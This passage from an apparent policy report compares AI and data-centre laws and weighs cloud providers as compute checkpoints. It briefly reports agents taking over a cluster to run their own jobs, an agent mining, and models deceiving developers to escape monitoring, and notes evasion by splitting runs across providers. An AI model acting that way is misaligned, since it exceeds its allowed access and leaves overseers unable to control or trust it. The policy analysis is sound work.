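| EU AI Act | In force for new models | Developers | Indirectly | Indirectly, with more detail in the voluntary code |
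| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Cloud operators and commercial landlords | Yes | Only as ordinary unauthorised access |
| UK bill | Introduced November 2025 | Large data centres, including landlords | Through general security duties | Not specifically |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers | Through published plans to protect weights | Partly, as escape from oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers | Through published safety plans | Partly |

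The rules for administrators mostly apply to the provider, while the rules for AI models apply to the developer. NIS2 requires a cloud operator to control its own administrators, but the operator usually has no control over the people and agents that a customer makes administrators.

None of these laws requires a person to approve a large job before it starts, or limits how many GPUs an agent may use. California comes closest by requiring developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

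An agent that took over a cluster and ran its own jobs, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might not meet that definition, because nobody was injured and it is debatable whether the deception was serious enough. A smaller case, such as ROME's mining, would almost certainly not meet it.

Ordinary computer-crime laws forbid using a computer without permission. But they generally depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to an AI agent, and they don't require companies to set up quotas or admission checks in advance.

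### Objections to using providers as checkpoints

Customers may object that monitoring invades their privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the data, that only the largest customers would be affected, and that a provider could limit its reports to reasonable suspicions of a violation. Rahman and Tajdari say that their nine readings contain no code, weights or training data.

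The second reply is less reassuring for detailed physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. In similar research, users' text was reconstructed from signs of which parts of a model were active. A probe that can identify training may therefore also reveal trade secrets, so the provider should process the readings on the spot and keep only the answer. Government access is a separate concern. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022, US authorities used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

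Cost is a reasonable concern for small providers, since a neocloud with a few hundred servers may not be able to afford a compliance department as a hyperscaler can. Heim and colleagues would exempt most small providers by covering only clusters large enough to train frontier models, and would ask agencies such as NIST to support free tools. The exemption would spare small providers the cost, but it would also leave out many of the companies whose security looked weakest in the ClusterMAX tests. It would make sense to give small providers basic duties, such as identity checks and separate administrator accounts, and require only large providers to identify workloads.

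The proposals also give more power to companies and governments that are already powerful. Several large providers develop AI models themselves, and a provider that can identify and cut off customers may use that ability against a competitor. NVIDIA's refusal to sell to some buyers shows that a private company can already set rules that no legislature has passed. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and Heim and colleagues call for an appeals process. Both would help, but an appeal that takes weeks is of little use to a developer whose training run has stopped.

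A developer could split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable job. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the run needs 10²⁷, the developer must use more than ten providers to stay below the limit at each. Heim and colleagues argue that few companies have that much capacity, and that coordinating the work would be slow and conspicuous. They also suggest that providers compare records while protecting commercial secrets. This works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines, so it depends on the accuracy of the classifiers.

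In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) supports usage reports and audits of data centres, but accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if distributed training across distant sites improved, or if developers needed far less computing power. Developers could also move their work to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues would make access to advanced chips depend on adopting the same system, which assumes that the US and its allies continue to control the supply.

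Oversight is hardest when the developer is also the compute provider, as Google is for most of its own models. Such a company has little reason to report itself, and no outside provider holds a second set of records. For these companies, Heim and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection and direct inspections by a regulator.
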